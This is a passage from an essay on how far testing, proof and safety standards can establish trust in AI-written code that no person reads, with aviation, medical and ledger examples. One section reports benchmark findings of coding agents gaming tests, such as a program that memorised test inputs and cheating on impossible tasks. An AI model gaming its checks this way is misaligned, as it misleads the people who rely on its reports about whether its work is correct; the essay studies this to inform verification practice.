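Defenders of checking can reply that speed is easy to measure and that a better specification would rule out both programs. They are right about each example, but somebody has to notice the omission before anyone can correct it. Loukides and Henney also suspect that when people select generated code by what they can measure, its unmeasured qualities will get worse. But they expect readability to stop mattering once people can trust a model's output as they trust a compiler's.

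Checks can also reveal problems nobody expected, as the failed proof for absolute value shows. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura argues that proving exposes hidden assumptions, whereas tests based on the same wrong assumptions as the code find nothing. In the absolute-value case, however, somebody had already specified that the result must never be negative. Proofs and fuzzing are good at finding unexpected inputs that violate a stated property, but they help much less when nobody has stated the property.

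People who read code also miss faults. De Moura says that code review would not reveal the timing fault in his encryption example and can't reliably catch flaws that an attacker has deliberately made subtle. The argument also works only for code that people can read. It is a reason to read at least some of the code that has gone unread, but if code is unreadable, it can only be a reason to make the agents write something simpler or to keep the program out of use.

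### If the specification were perfect

The argument from unspecified faults would fail if a specification stated everything people want from a program, including its speed, and a valid proof showed that the program met it. A reader would then have no faults left to find. But people would first have to know that the specification was complete, and reading the code is one way they find out that it isn't.

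Seemann's doubts about what a developer can know would disappear as well, since the proof would give her better grounds for confidence than reading the code did. Most of De Millo and colleagues' case would also disappear. Their complaint that proofs go unread would no longer apply, because the checker verifies them, and a perfect specification is by definition one that somebody has translated correctly from what people wanted. Their warning about safeguards would still hold, because hardware can fail even when the program is correct.

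Someone would still have to answer for any harm the code caused. Liability is a good reason to have an identifiable person or company behind every release, but a company can pay compensation without understanding its code.

Naur's argument holds up best, because a specification that is perfect today may be wrong after the next change in tax law. If agents could write and prove a new program each time, people would no longer need to know why each part of the old code was written as it was. To write the next specification, they would still need to know how the program relates to the business or machine it serves. By Naur's argument, they would then need to understand the specification and its purpose, but not the code.

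## The case for setting the standard by the harm a failure could do

Some engineers, along with regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices, think the evidence a program needs should depend on how much harm a failure could do and how hard that harm would be to undo, rather than on one rule for all code. Someone who asks an agent for a script to rename holiday photos can copy the folder, run the script and look at the result. Nobody needs to read the script, so it hardly matters whether anyone could. Software that controls a medical pump needs stronger evidence because a failure could do a patient irreversible harm.

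### Which properties, of which program

People need to know what the evidence covers before they can decide how much is enough. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that programmers should stop talking about "formally verified software" and instead use the more accurate phrase "formally verifying X properties of Y". For example, the proofs that Anthropic announced in October cover security properties such as freedom from certain crashes, so an image decoder with such a proof could still turn every picture upside down.

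Loosely calling software "verified" used to do less harm. When researchers used the word for the seL4 operating system core, listeners could assume they had proved something substantial, because the work was so demanding that their reputations depended on it. Other researchers had also reviewed the work and built on it. Even then, Keles notes, such systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of software by ten and that of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. Nobody has measured either figure, but the worry is reasonable, because once a proof takes little effort, its existence is no longer evidence that a careful person chose what to prove.

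Keles also thinks that much software has no complete definition of correctness. In an earlier essay, Keles (2025) observed that algorithms, data formats, protocols and safety-critical systems typically have formal specifications, but that most programs have none, and many don't even have an informal one. The later essay compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, which does a well-defined job behind a simple interface. A user interface is like the seat, which nobody has a formula for. It has to meet general guidelines and customers' demands, and it is partly a matter of taste. The developers of a travel site could prove that its "cancel" button never charges a card, but not that the page is pleasant to use, because nobody can write down exactly what that means.

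This is a good argument about what people can prove, but it doesn't settle how much proof they should demand. Software close to its users can be dangerous. A medical pump's display is as close to its users as a photo app's, and a patient who misreads it could die. Code deep inside a game may have an exact specification and do no damage when it fails. People therefore have to judge separately how bad a failure would be and how completely they can define correct behaviour. The hardest programs are those where a failure could kill and the definition is incomplete.

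### How aviation grades its software

Civil aviation has graded software by harm for decades. Its main standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011. Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The answer determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. Some objectives require *independence*, meaning that the person who checks an item can't be the one who wrote it. The last column of the table, which is based on Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, shows how much of the code the tests have to exercise.

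| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries among passengers | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Much smaller safety margin or much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
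| D | Inconvenience, or a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None for safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose an aircraft should reverse its engines' thrust only if it is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, but the programmer has written "or" instead of "and". One test with both conditions true runs every statement. A second test with both false produces the opposite decision, and the faulty program passes both tests. Level A also requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. In one of these, the aircraft is on the ground with the lever untouched, and the program fails by reversing the thrust. Testing *n* independent conditions this way takes at least *n* + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, compared with 1,024 to try every combination.

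A tool can measure this coverage even if nobody can follow the code. Traceability is harder. Developers have to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so that the links can be followed in both directions. Code that matches no requirement may be a harmless leftover, or it may be *hidden behaviour*, something a program does that its users were not told about and its checks do not test for. An agent can easily label every line with a requirement, but if the code is unreadable, nobody can confirm the labels by inspecting it.

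The standard also has objectives for reviewing source code. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a guide from a company that sells tools for this work, lists several, including that the code follows the design and is accurate and consistent. Developers meet these objectives through both manual review and automated analysis. DO-178C therefore doesn't require anyone to read every line, but a developer whose code nobody could follow would struggle to meet all the objectives at the upper levels. The demands at Level D are much lighter. Under *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which sets out how the European aviation regulator, EASA, applies the standard, Level D source code isn't part of the data that define the certified design.

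### Where proof can replace tests and tools can replace readers

A supplement to DO-178C lets developers use proofs in place of some tests. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus did this for parts of the software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Engineers write a contract for each function, with a precondition and a postcondition, and then write the function in C. A tool tries to prove that the function meets its contract. Using proofs took less effort overall than testing each function, mainly because it made maintenance easier.

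Airbus engineers still reviewed the contracts by hand to confirm that each one specified every output in every situation, and they looked for code that matched no requirement. The supplement requires developers to find such code by "review or analysis (other than formal)", because no practical formal tool can reliably find all of it. The proofs had covered all the code that could run, so only unreachable code remained, and someone found it through an independent manual review of the source. This is the clearest case in aviation of a person reading code after a proof has succeeded, although the supplement would also accept another kind of non-formal analysis.

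*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, explained the thinking behind the supplement while it was still being drafted. Whenever someone translates a requirement into formal language, a review or analysis has to show that the translation is faithful. Brown and colleagues also expected that testing the finished machine code would "always remain mandatory", even if proof replaced some of the tests.

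Aviation allows code that nobody reads if a *qualified* tool produced it, meaning one that has been through a process much like the one for aircraft software. A program that turns diagrams into source code could insert an error, so it needs the highest of five qualification levels before developers can rely on it for Level A software, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Building trust in a model-based automatic code generator*. Its output has to match the diagram "with nothing left out, and nothing added". AdaCore's *TQL 1 Qualification of a Model Based Code Generator* (2016) explains that developers can then skip some of the review of the generated code. A description of AdaCore's generator in Military Embedded Systems goes further and promises that they can use the code "without any manual review". Thales has qualified a generator at the second-highest level for Level B software, according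 to Aviation Today (2017).

A language model could hardly qualify in this way. AdaCore's slides explain that a generator's requirements have to define every rule for translating the diagram into code. Nobody can write such a list for a language model. Developers might be able to qualify a checker instead. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated this for model checkers, complex programs that explore every possible behaviour of a design. The model checker would produce a certificate of its proof, and a separate program would check the certificate, so only the second program would need to qualify. The same arrangement could let an unqualified AI write both the code and the proof. It would help only with the objectives that a proof can meet, so people would still have to review the contracts and look for code that serves no purpose.

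EASA accepts DO-178C as one way to comply, but a manufacturer can also propose an alternative, which EASA will approve if it ensures an equivalent level of safety. Airbus used proof in this way before the supplement existed. A manufacturer with unreadable code and very good proofs could do the same, though EASA would have to agree that the evidence was equivalent.

### Cars, factories and medical devices

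The general standard for industrial safety systems, IEC 61508, has four safety levels, and so does ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars. The car levels depend on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. Both standards recommend methods more or less strongly according to the level. At the top level, they highly recommend the same strict test coverage that aviation requires. Because these are recommendations, a manufacturer has some room to justify other evidence in place of a review.

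*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that Amazon Web Services developed with the car parts supplier AUMOVIO. According to the paper, developers doing safety-critical work have to review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards before accepting it. The assistant therefore lets developers start a check on any code themselves, instead of leaving that decision to the model that wrote the code. Nine developers tried the assistant for two weeks on live projects and reported using the checking tool more than the tools for writing and editing code.

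Medical rules leave more to the manufacturer. IEC 62304, the main standard for medical software, has three classes based on the injury a failure could cause, and ISO 14971 covers risk management. *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, argues that AI-written code can meet these rules even if no human had read it at first. According to Innolitics, no code complies by itself, because compliance depends on the evidence that surrounds it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "never sees the code itself", only the documents and test results that describe it.

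Innolitics starts by treating the AI-written program as a black box and building a *wrapper* around it, a layer of ordinary software that rejects bad inputs, catches crashes and blocks outputs outside the expected range. But its engineers also review and repair the program itself, and they limit the length and complexity of functions. The method mostly brings unread code up to standard, and it helps much less with code that nobody can read.

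### What regulators have said about AI-written code

Recent work on AI by the FDA and EASA mainly covers AI that runs inside a product, rather than ordinary software that an AI wrote. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices containing generative AI. In it, the FDA ranks risk by how strongly the AI directs people towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself, and by how bad a wrong output would be, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The FDA also warns that such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing of a representative sample to be practical, as reported by RAPS (2026), a society of regulatory professionals.

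That warning applies less to a conventional program that an agent wrote, because the program stays the same after its release and developers can limit the inputs it accepts. The two measures of risk would suit such a program well, though the FDA didn't propose them for that purpose. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is moving towards separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation. The article covers systems on show, including AI for the cockpit and for certification work.

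Stanford Law School's article on StrongDM's factory claims that no regulatory framework addresses software made this way. That may be true of ordinary business software, but in aviation DO-178C's objectives apply whoever or whatever wrote the code. The standard doesn't settle how independence should work for agents. A second copy of the model that wrote the code might count as an independent reviewer on paper, despite the shared blind spots that the article warns about. The article adds that no procurement checklist includes a question for vendors about these blind spots.

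Vendors already sell AI tools for this market. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises a product that combines AI-written code with formal proof and full tracing of requirements. The product is for developers who must meet existing rules, whatever regulators later decide about agents.

### A photo filter, a payment ledger and an insulin pump

Suppose an agent has written three programs that no person can follow. The first is a photo filter that makes pictures look like old film. If it goes wrong, the user sees an ugly picture and goes back to the original. "Looks like old film" has no formal definition, so it makes sense to check the filter with some automated tests and have a person look at the results. The developer should also run it in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can't overwrite the originals or connect to the internet. Without a sandbox,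 the program would no longer be low-stakes, because a fault or hidden behaviour could delete the user's photos or send them to a stranger. With one, the filter is acceptable even though its code is unreadable.

The second program is a ledger that records payments between accounts. A one-cent error on each of 10 million daily payments would add up to $100,000 a day. But much of what a ledger should do is easy to state exactly. When Ann pays Bob $50, her balance must fall by $50, his must rise by $50 and every other balance must stay the same. If Ann's phone loses its connection and sends the request twice, the ledger must charge her only once.

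A team could reasonably demand proofs of these properties. They could also write a simple verified version and a fast production version, run both on the same inputs and compare the results, as Keles (2025) recommends. They could keep a separate, readable record of every payment instruction, so that people could recalculate the balances if the ledger failed. They might not recover money that somebody had already withdrawn, but they would know what had happened. An unreadable program could meet all these demands, but it would be harder to trust with refunds, fraud checks and disputes, where the rules are less exact.

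The third program controls an insulin pump, using blood sugar readings from a sensor to decide how much insulin to deliver. Too much insulin can kill the patient, and it can't be removed once delivered. Engineers can state some requirements precisely, such as a maximum dose in any hour and an alarm when the sensor stops working. They can't fully define the right dose, which depends on meals, exercise, illness and sensor errors, so the manufacturer would need clinical evidence as well as proofs. Testing alone could not show that the failure rate is low enough for such a device.

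One compromise is to put a small, readable and proved program between the unreadable controller and the motor, to block any dose over a set limit. This resembles the Innolitics wrapper and would prevent the worst overdoses. But the controller could still kill a patient, because a limit high enough for a large meal also allows a dose that could harm someone who skipped the meal, and the program can't help when the controller delivers too little.

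If the pump had to meet something like Level A, its manufacturer would need independent checks and a confirmed purpose for every part of the code. Unreadable code probably couldn't meet that standard today. It might if the manufacturer could prove much more about the controller than a dose limit, but someone would first have to work out what else to prove.

### Objections from both sides

People who think someone should understand all code can object that the harm a failure could do is hard to foresee. Suppose that the photo filter includes a routine for opening compressed images, and a second developer copies that routine into a program that displays X-rays. A small loss of detail that nobody noticed in a holiday photo might hide a fracture in an X-ray. The agent that wrote the routine met the right standard for a photo filter, which was the only standard it was asked to meet.

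Aviation makes whoever reuses software responsible for it. EASA requires reused software to meet the level of its new use, so a program that was good enough for Level B can't simply move into a Level A system. The applicant must examine its record in earlier installations, and anyone who modifies it must analyse what the change affects. Medical manufacturers have a similar duty for "software of unknown provenance". Innolitics lists every such component in a product and checks each one for known vulnerabilities.

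This works because a regulator has to approve the finished aircraft or device. Most software needs no such approval, and a developer may not know that an agent has copied a routine from elsewhere. Unreadable code makes the problem worse. Engineers can raise a readable program to a higher level by writing the missing requirements and doing the missing reviews afterwards, at great expense. If they can't follow the code, they may have to have an agent rewrite it from a better specification.

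Defenders of unread code have the opposite complaint, that fixed levels require paperwork which adds little safety. Moy and Ledinot do report that aviation projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. They also report that between 1992, when the previous version of the standard appeared, and 2013, nobody attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. That record is impressive, but it leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. It also can't show which of the standard's objectives were responsible.

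AI may make the paperwork less informative. When people wrote every document by hand, a complete set was at least a sign that somebody had thought about the program. An agent can produce the set in an afternoon. Zinovyeva and colleagues found that AI-written C code scored better on their automated rules than code AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped. They attributed this to what the rules measure and did not take it as evidence that the AI's code was better. Their rules were simple text patterns, and they say production work needs proper analysis tools. But developers who reward agents for passing any fixed list of checks should likewise expect higher scores that don't show the code is better.

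Supporters of proof can also ask why anyone should accept weaker evidence for low-stakes code if agents can soon prove things about every program with very little time or money. This is a strong objection to grading the machine's work by harm, but it is less convincing for people's work. Somebody still has to decide which properties matter and check that the formal version expresses them correctly, so an engineer with one day for the three programs should spend it on the pump.

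## How much can testing show?

A program that has run 1,000 times without failing may still fail on the next run. But the clean runs do limit how often it is likely to fail, and that limit is easy to work out. The limit is quite reassuring for a photo filter but far too weak for software that controls an aircraft.

### What a clean record is worth

Let *p* be the probability that the program fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program that fails once in 100 runs has only a 0.004 per cent chance of getting through 1,000, so 1,000 clean runs all but rule out a failure rate that high. A program that fails once in 1,000 runs would get through them 37 per cent of the time, so they tell us little about whether it is that bad. Statisticians often draw the line at 5 per cent:

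(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 1,000 clean runs, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the program fails on fewer than 3 runs in 1,000. "95 per cent confident" means that a program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 runs.

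The same formula applies to hours of use. Some equipment in civil aircraft has to fail less often than once in a billion hours. To be 95 per cent confident of that, testers would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that average to 114 years.

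As a shortcut, they also considered extrapolating from how fast a program improves, since testers usually repair it whenever it fails. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years.

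Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit their 1993 paper, which reached much the same conclusion. They had argued that society could use such systems with limited confidence, do without them, or openly accept a higher risk. They complain that later writers credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They had set no fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do.

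Prior knowledge also matters. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To claim much more, they need other evidence, such as a simple design or long experience with similar programs. Unreadable code rarely has a simple design, and if a new AI model wrote it, there may be little experience with similar programs.

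Computers have become much faster since 1993, which helps most in testing programs that make few decisions. Suppose an insulin pump chooses a dose every five minutes, and a computer can simulate each choice in a thousandth of a second. A thousand computers could then simulate three billion hours of use, or 36 billion choices, in ten hours. The hard part would be generating three billion hours of realistic meals, illnesses and sensor errors, and knowing the right dose every time. Littlewood and Strigini point out that once testing is easy, the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and its source of right answers can be trusted.

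### Attackers, new uses and new versions

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the test inputs resemble those the program will receive in use, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't. The absolute-value function would almost certainly pass a million random tests, and the bound would correctly put its failure rate on such inputs below 3 in a million. But an attacker who knows its one bad input can send that input every time. Fuzzing is more useful here because it searches for inputs that cause failures, but for the same reason a million clean fuzzing runs don't count as a million runs of ordinary use.

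Ordinary tests can also miss the weaknesses that attackers look for. Compagna (2026) reports a trial of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities. The model passed the functional checks in 59.8 per cent of the tasks, but the security checks in only 19.0 per cent. Compagna was writing for a company that sells security products, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the gap is still large enough to justify testing for security separately.

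The bound can also fail without an attacker. If a payment ledger has handled only dollars, ten million correct payments are weak evidence that it will handle yen correctly, because yen has no cents.

Changes to the program cause a similar problem. Strictly speaking, each new version starts with no clean runs, because the old ones belong to a different program. If the code is readable, a programmer can often argue that changing the colour of a button can't affect payments, and so keep most of the old evidence. If nobody can follow the code, the programmer needs a tool that can show the two parts are separate. If an agent rewrites the whole program, the record of clean runs no longer applies, although the agent can rerun the old tests.

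### How a test knows the right answer

An *oracle* is whatever testers use to decide whether a program's output is right. A person can work out the answers to a few dozen tests in advance, but not to a million. Fuzzers look for crashes because they are easy to recognise, but many wrong programs never crash.

*Property-based testing* avoids this problem by checking a rule that every correct answer must obey. For the ledger, a tool could generate thousands of random transfers and check that the total amount of money never changes, without anyone having to work out the correct balances. However, the test only catches errors that break the rule. If the ledger paid the wrong person, the total would stay the same and the test would still pass.

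Mutation testing, one of Robert Martin's constraints, checks the tests by making small changes to the program and seeing whether any test fails. In the absolute-value function, a tool might change "if *x* is below 0" to "if *x* is below −1". The tests on −5, 0 and 7 would still pass, so the programmer learns that she needs a test on −1. But she could add that test and still never think of the lowest number, because the program has no code for that case, so the tool can't change it.

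Another method is to hide some tests from whoever writes the code, as StrongDM does with its scenarios. But if an agent learns after every attempt whether the hidden tests passed, and makes hundreds of attempts, it can gradually fit its code to those too. The safest hidden tests are ones that nobody has used before.

Testers can also compare the program's outputs with those of a second program written for the same purpose. If the two give different answers, at least one is wrong. The Airbus A310 made this kind of comparison in flight, in the system that controlled its slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces on the wings. Two programs ran on different microprocessors, and if their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. With three programs, a system can use the answer that most of them give. But comparison can't detect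 a mistake that all the programs make in the same way.

### Programs that fail together

In the 1980s many engineers assumed that programs written separately would rarely fail on the same input. If that were true, the billion-hour target would be much easier to reach. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, a majority vote will go wrong about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli point out that if the failures aren't independent, the chance of a wrong vote could be around a million times higher. Confirming independence by experiment would take about as much testing as the vote was supposed to save.

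Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption on less demanding programs. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and checked the answers against those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

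Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can be in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one student forgot the second case.

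Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and concluded fairly cautiously that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference, and many pairs of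 programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from a mistake in geometry. Under the specification, a program must determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the first circle can be enormous even though a small one would cover them.

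Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This drop overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better ones could outvote it. The share with no failures rose more modestly, from 56 per cent of single programs to 68 per cent of groups. When two of the three programs shared the geometry mistake, the vote chose the wrong answer.

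Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on a wider range of problems, 224 from programming contests. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent. That was less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent of it when all the programs came from the same model. A team that wants a second opinion from AI should therefore get it from a different model, but it shouldn't treat agreement as proof.

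### When one model writes the code and the tests

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's own faulty code misleads it when it then writes tests. They had five models write programs for tasks from three standard collections and kept only the faulty ones, except those whose faults were easiest to find. Each model then wrote tests both by continuing the conversation that contained the faulty program and by starting a new one with only the task description.

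Tests written from the description alone caught about 25 per cent of the faults, compared with about 14 per cent for tests written after the code. All five models did better without the code. When a model had both the description and the code, its tests were almost as poor as when it had only the code, which suggests that it treated the program's behaviour as correct. Asking it to reason first or to check its own tests didn't eliminate the difference.

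The weaker tests, those written after the code, still ran more than 95 per cent of the program's lines on average with every model. But running a line doesn't expose a bug if the test expects the wrong result. Coverage figures like those in the aviation standard are therefore weak evidence that code is correct unless the expected results come from a source other than the code.

Most of the models in this study were small and cheap, so the strongest models may well do better. Even so, writing the tests first, in a separate session, takes almost no extra effort, but it is far from sufficient, since the better method missed three out of four faults.

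### Agents that game their tests

The mistakes described so far could all be honest, but an agent can also game its tests by making them pass without doing what they were meant to check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system core of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding new requirements.

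The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. On tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the difference between the two pass rates never exceeded 21 percentage points. On tasks that needed more than 25,000, it reached 100 points in the worst case, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some large tasks went well. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably help.

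Zhao and colleagues treat the whole difference between visible and hidden test results as gaming, which is probably too harsh. Some of it was clearly deliberate, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent that honestly built each feature but failed to make them work together would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use the program, because the visible tests were misleading either way.

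*ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates cheating by setting tasks that no honest program can pass, so any pass is a cheat. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. In *SpecBench*, however, stronger models had smaller gaps. The two results are compatible, because a stronger model may need to cheat less often but be better at it when honest work fails.

Newer models and clear instructions have reduced the problem. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0 per cent of impossible coding problems, and on 37.5 per cent when told not to. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 37.5 and 20.0 per cent. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when told not to (31.6 per cent, compared with 24.0). These tasks were designed to elicit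 cheating, and the rates should be much lower in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

Gaming the tests undermines the 3/*n* bound more than unintentional bugs do, because a program that has memorised its tests will fail on almost everything else. Fresh hidden tests largely solve this problem, because the program can't have been fitted to them.

### A crash that went away

A test can also pass because it checks too little. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, published by Trail of Bits in December 2025, describes a crash in Vendetect, the security company's tool for finding copied source code. The developer running it asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a program's memory, and submitted a long rewrite with a detailed explanation.

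The reviewer, who had written Vendetect, found the explanation plausible. When he ran the new version, it no longer crashed, but it also reported nothing. The problem was that the developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in a capital letter, and his Mac treated them as the same file. Git, the program Vendetect uses to read a project's history, had correctly reported an error. The function was not at fault, because its inputs could make it call itself only a few times.

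Both sides can use this story. Anyone who had checked only for crashes would have accepted a useless program, and the reviewer needed to know the tool well to be sure that the original function was sound. But he caught the mistake by running the program, not by reading the code, and the existing unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, failed as they should have. Keles argues that this is a great strength of testing. A failed test shows only that at least one bad input exists, but people can reproduce and check the failure even if they can't follow the code.

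### What the defenders can reply

Defenders of unread code can accept the arithmetic and point out that reading doesn't produce a failure rate either. A reviewer who has read every line and found nothing wrong still can't say whether the program will fail once in a thousand runs or once in a billion. Regulators can't measure such rates in advance either. Littlewood and Strigini summed up DO-178B, the predecessor of today's aviation standard, as demanding a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could demonstrate it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They admit that some people called this a caricature.

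This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reading could fill the gap left by 340,000 years of testing, but it doesn't make reading useless. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a program fails rarely from evidence that it has no faults. Testing mainly provides the first kind, while careful review and proof provide the second. The second kind matters more when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker can exploit a fault that ordinary users would meet once in a thousand years.

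The defenders' other reply is that very little software has to be so reliable. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day and wants its new ledger to make less than one mistake a day. It could run 30 million past payments, about three days' worth, through the new program and compare the results with its existing records. If they all matched, and the records were right, the bank could be 95 per cent confident of meeting that target for similar payments. It would still need other evidence about fraud and unusual cases.

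An app that 10 million people use for an hour a day would reach three billion hours of use in 300 days, if its makers left it unchanged for that long. Its users would be doing the testing, which is acceptable for an app that can do little harm but not for an insulin pump.

For the photo filter, it might be enough to know that it spoils fewer than one picture in 100. Showing this takes 300 good pictures in a row, which one person could check in an afternoon.

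## How much can a proof show?

If a photo filter produces 300 good pictures in a row, it probably spoils fewer than one in 100, but no number of good pictures can show that it never spoils one. A proof can show that a program never breaks a stated rule. For the absolute-value function, the proof took one short argument for each branch of the code. Most useful programs also contain loops, which repeat the same instructions a number of times that depends on the input, so a proof can't deal with every repetition separately.

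### A loop that finds the largest number

```
largest(a, n):
    m = a[0]
    i = 1
    while i < n:
        if a[i] > m:
            m = a[i]
        i = i + 1
    return m
```

This function takes a list *a* of *n* whole numbers, from *a*[0] to *a*[*n* − 1]. It stores the first number as the largest so far, *m*, replaces *m* whenever it reaches a larger number, and returns *m* at the end. For the list 3, 8, 5, *m* starts at 3 and changes to 8, so the function returns 8.

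The precondition is that *n* is at least 1, because an empty list has no largest number. The postcondition is that no number in the list is larger than *m*, and that *m* is itself in the list. Without the second part, a function that always returned the largest number the computer can store would meet the contract.

The proof depends on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that *i* is between 1 and *n*, and that *m* is the largest of the first *i* numbers. The function meets its contract if five statements, the *proof obligations*, are all true:

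1. The invariant is true at the start. At that point *i* is 1 and *m* is *a*[0], which is the largest of the first one number.
2. Each pass through the loop keeps it true. If *a*[*i*] is larger than *m*, it is also larger than everything before it, and the program makes it the new *m*. If not, *m* is already large enough. Either way, *m* is now the largest of the first *i* + 1 numbers, and the program adds 1 to *i*.
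3. When the loop ends, the postcondition is true. The loop ends only when *i* is no longer less than *n*. The invariant says that *i* is at most *n*, so *i* equals *n*, and *m* is the largest of all *n* numbers.
4. The loop does end, because *n* − *i* falls by 1 on each pass and can't go below 0.
5. The program never reads outside the list. It reads *a*[0], which exists because *n* is at least 1, and it reads *a*[*i*] only when *i* is less than *n*.

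The invariant is true at the start and every pass keeps it true, so it is true after any number of passes. The same five arguments therefore cover a list of any length, whether it has three numbers or three billion.

If the programmer had written "while *i* ≤ *n*" by mistake, the loop would run one time too many and read *a*[*n*], which lies just past the end of the list. In a test on 3, 8 and 5, the program would still return 8 if the next place in memory held a small number, but the fifth obligation would fail whatever the memory held.

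### Solvers, checkers and invariants

A tool can derive the obligations from the code, the contract and the invariant by fixed rules, but they must then be proved. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, passes each one to a *solver*, a program that looks for values that would make the obligation false. For the branch of the second obligation in which *m* stays the same, the solver looks for a list in which *m* is at least as large as each of the first *i* numbers and *a*[*i*], but smaller than one of the first *i* + 1 numbers. The first *i* + 1 numbers are the first *i* numbers and *a*[*i*], so no such list exists and the obligation holds.

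In Lean and a similar language, Rocq, a person or an AI usually writes out the proof and a checker confirms each step. In research notes from zkSecurity, an engineer gives an example that includes 20 lines of "cryptic code" whose only purpose is to get Lean to accept the proof. The engineer can partly read such code but suspects that this skill is becoming obsolete.

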